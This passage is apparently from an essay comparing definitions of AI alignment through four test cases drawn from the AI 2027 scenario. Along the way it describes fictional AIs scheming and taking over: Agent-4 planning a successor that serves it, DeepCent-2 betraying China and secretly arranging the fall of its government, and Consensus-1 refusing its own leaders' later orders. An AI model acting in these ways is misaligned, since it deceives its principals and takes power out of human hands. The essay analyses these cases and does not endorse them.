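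We could therefore call a set of AIs aligned when their combined effects are acceptable to the people affected. Two AIs would fail this test if each served its owner faithfully but together they drove both companies to cut safety checks, as in the numerical example in the previous section. This definition comes closest to supporting the argument about the endings, because it covers the competitors' AIs too.

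### Four test cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on cases where they disagree. The table calls them intent alignment, a competitive solution and society-wide alignment.

| Case | Intent alignment | Competitive solution | Society-wide alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4, with DeepCent deleted from the world | Still misaligned | OpenBrain's slower method becomes affordable | Still misaligned |
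| Two identical AIs, only one of them in a race | Same verdict on both | The method that made them may be a solution for only one developer | Verdict may differ |
| A perfect method that takes ten years, when the rival needs two months | Any AI it produces is aligned | Not a solution | Probably misaligned, if the rival's AI is dangerous |
| An AI faithful to a principal whose only aim is to win | Aligned | Could be one | Misaligned, if losing would be unacceptable to others |

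Suppose DeepCent and its AIs vanished the night before the vote and nothing changed inside OpenBrain's datacentres. Agent-4 would still have the same aims and still plan to build a successor that serves it. OpenBrain, however, would be in a much better position. Its American competitors release AIs in July 2027 that are close to what it had in January, which suggests a lead of roughly six months over its remaining competitors. The slower method takes about three months, so OpenBrain could use it and stay ahead without a merger or help from the government.

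Agent-4 would still fail the society-wide test, because it could take over without China's help. The later scenario from the AI Futures Project adds closer rivals, and its Agent-4 is misaligned too. This is weak support, since the author chose that outcome, but readers can easily understand the claim that the AI stayed misaligned while its competitors changed.

If DeepCent had never existed, OpenBrain might have trained its models more patiently and never built anything like Agent-4. That is a different thought experiment, because it changes the AI's history and so probably the AI itself. The AI's dependence on the competitor here is again causal.

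If a company with no competitors ran an identical copy of Safer-2, and its leaders wanted exactly what OpenBrain's leaders want, either both copies would be trying to do what their principals want or neither would. The race may give OpenBrain's copy more opportunities to misbehave, for example if its overseers become too busy to read its reasoning. But if both copies would misbehave when given such an opportunity, both already fall short of the scenario's standard, and the race would only expose the fault in one of them sooner. If the race led OpenBrain to retrain its copy, the two would no longer be identical.

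The society-wide definition can give different verdicts on OpenBrain's copy and its twin. The copy might belong to a group of AIs that together cause a disaster, while its twin works in peace. But the difference is in the group, so this isn't the pair of cases that the argument was missing. Similarly, one careful driver can be part of a traffic jam while an equally careful driver is on an empty road, and we learn nothing about either one's driving from that. Competitors are part of the definition of society-wide alignment because they are members of the society, but it doesn't follow that they are part of the definition of any one AI's alignment.

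### A perfect method that arrives too late

The ten-year method shows the main weakness of intent alignment. If OpenBrain knew for certain that a particular training method would produce an aligned AI in 2037, then on Christiano's definition it would know how to build an aligned AI, even though it might no longer exist by 2030. A critic could fairly say that a definition under which this is a success is useless to anyone who has to make decisions.

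Calling a model "aligned" can also give false comfort. Early in the scenario, OpenBrain reassures the government that Agent-1 has been "aligned" so that it will refuse malicious requests. This claim covers only one model's behaviour, so officials can't infer from it whether later models will be safe or whether the company will have time to make them safe. An aligned model might also build an unaligned successor by mistake, and it is surely more likely to do so if it is rushed.

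One can reply that a narrow definition is supposed to leave things out. A drug that takes ten years to work is useless to a patient whose disease kills in two months, but its fault is slowness rather than failure to treat the disease. Researchers should look for ways to speed it up or keep the patient alive, whereas they should replace a drug that doesn't work. Similarly, if Safer-2 built a misaligned Safer-3 because OpenBrain hurried it, the remedy would be to give Safer-2 more time rather than better motives. Christiano doesn't insist on calling his narrow problem "alignment", but he thinks it needs a name.

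The reply is a good defense of the definition, but it is less useful to a committee that has to act, because the committee also needs to know whether it can use the method without falling too far behind competitors.

Under the competitive standard, the ten-year method isn't a solution, but oddly, the same method can be a solution at one time and not at another. A method that takes three months would count as a solution in mid-2026, when OpenBrain has a six-month lead, but not in August 2027, when its lead is two months. It might count again after the merger in November.

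Whether many ordinary words apply depends on circumstances. An evacuation plan's adequacy, for example, depends on how fast the ship is sinking, but the meaning of "adequate" is still clear. Defining alignment relative to competitors likewise does no harm as long as people apply the definition to solutions and not to AIs.

A more practical worry is that the competitive standard treats the rival's pace as fixed, when people can change it. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is an example. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". On this reasoning, competitors determine which safety measures a company can take. That may be true of one company acting alone, but if people build this assumption into the definition of a solution,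 they may discard a slow, reliable method without asking whether anyone could slow the competitors down.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to today's safe applications. If the agreement lasted ten years, there would be time to use the ten-year method, even if it got no faster. In Carlsmith's terms, the world would avoid the alignment problem for a decade and then be in a position to solve it. Keeping the agreement in force for that long would be very hard, but the difficulty would then be political.

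### A principal who only wants to win

Suppose a leader cares only about beating a rival country and has an AI that is sincerely trying to help. The AI is intent-aligned, even though the leader's goal refers to a competitor. If that competitor disappeared, the AI would have nothing left to do, but it would still be intent-aligned because it would be just as willing to do what the leader wanted.

The AI may also meet the competitive standard, since its principal has no other values that would slow it down. It might even perform Yudkowsky's pivotal act, if winning meant preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI and didn't kill too many people. This result is uncomfortable but right for standards that cover only whether humans avoid the worst, and not whether the winner deserves to win.

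Under society-wide alignment, the verdict is that something has gone wrong, which is more natural, but it is hard to specify what. If both countries' leaders want only to win, no outcome can satisfy both, so no amount of work on their AIs could make the pair aligned. If we instead judge the outcome by a standard that doesn't depend on what the leaders want, such as whether ordinary people in both countries live decent lives, "aligned" means little more than "turns out well". Bad leadership, an unjust treaty and perhaps even an asteroid strike would then count as alignment failures.

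Defenders of the broad definition could narrow it to outcomes that AIs bring about and that all of their principals would reject. This excludes asteroids but still covers the two companies that cut their safety checks, since neither owner wanted the result. It also excludes one country's conquest of another, because the conqueror would not reject it. Widening the definition again to cover the losers brings back the question of how much they can fairly complain about, which belongs to political philosophy whether or not AIs are involved.

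The broad definition is still a useful warning that testing AIs one at a time isn't enough. But using the same word for both properties causes confusion. If an inspector reports only that "the AIs are misaligned", the government can't tell whether to retrain one of them or negotiate with another country. In the second case, it would be clearer to report that each AI is aligned with its principal and that the principals are in a destructive race.

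### Whether the slowdown ending solves alignment

People sometimes describe the slowdown ending as the one in which OpenBrain solves alignment. This is true of particular AIs, if alignment means intent alignment. The scenario presents Safer-2 and Safer-4 as aligned with a Spec that the Oversight Committee controls. DeepCent-2 is misaligned throughout.

Consensus-1 is a harder case, because its duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order. Suppose that in 2031 the American leaders want to break the treaty and Consensus-1 refuses to help. It isn't trying to do what they want, so it isn't intent-aligned with them, even though it is working exactly as designed and their predecessors agreed to that design. We can call it aligned with the treaty, as AI 2027 speaks of aligning a superintelligence to a document, but half of the bargain behind that treaty came from a misaligned AI. In this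 sense, after learning to build AIs that serve its leaders, OpenBrain helps give lasting power to one that will serve them only within limits.

Whether OpenBrain has a competitive solution depends on whom we count as the developer. OpenBrain alone would lose its lead by using the method, but the United States can use it and stay ahead by drawing on the merged companies' computing power. DeepCent never has the chance to use it. If only the stronger side can use a solution without falling behind, the weaker side is left with a misaligned AI, and the good outcome then depends on the stronger side being strong enough to bargain with that AI or defeat it.

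The ending does better by the standards of Yudkowsky and Carlsmith. Nearly everyone survives, the treaty ends the race, and people get most of the benefits they hoped for from superintelligence. Whether it meets Carlsmith's first condition is debatable, because DeepCent-2 betrays China and permanently keeps a share of space. Whether that counts as a bad kind of takeover probably depends on the size of the share and on whether the person judging is Chinese.

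"Solved" is much too strong as a claim about society as a whole, because two AIs have secretly arranged the fall of the Chinese government and the Oversight Committee may never give up its power.
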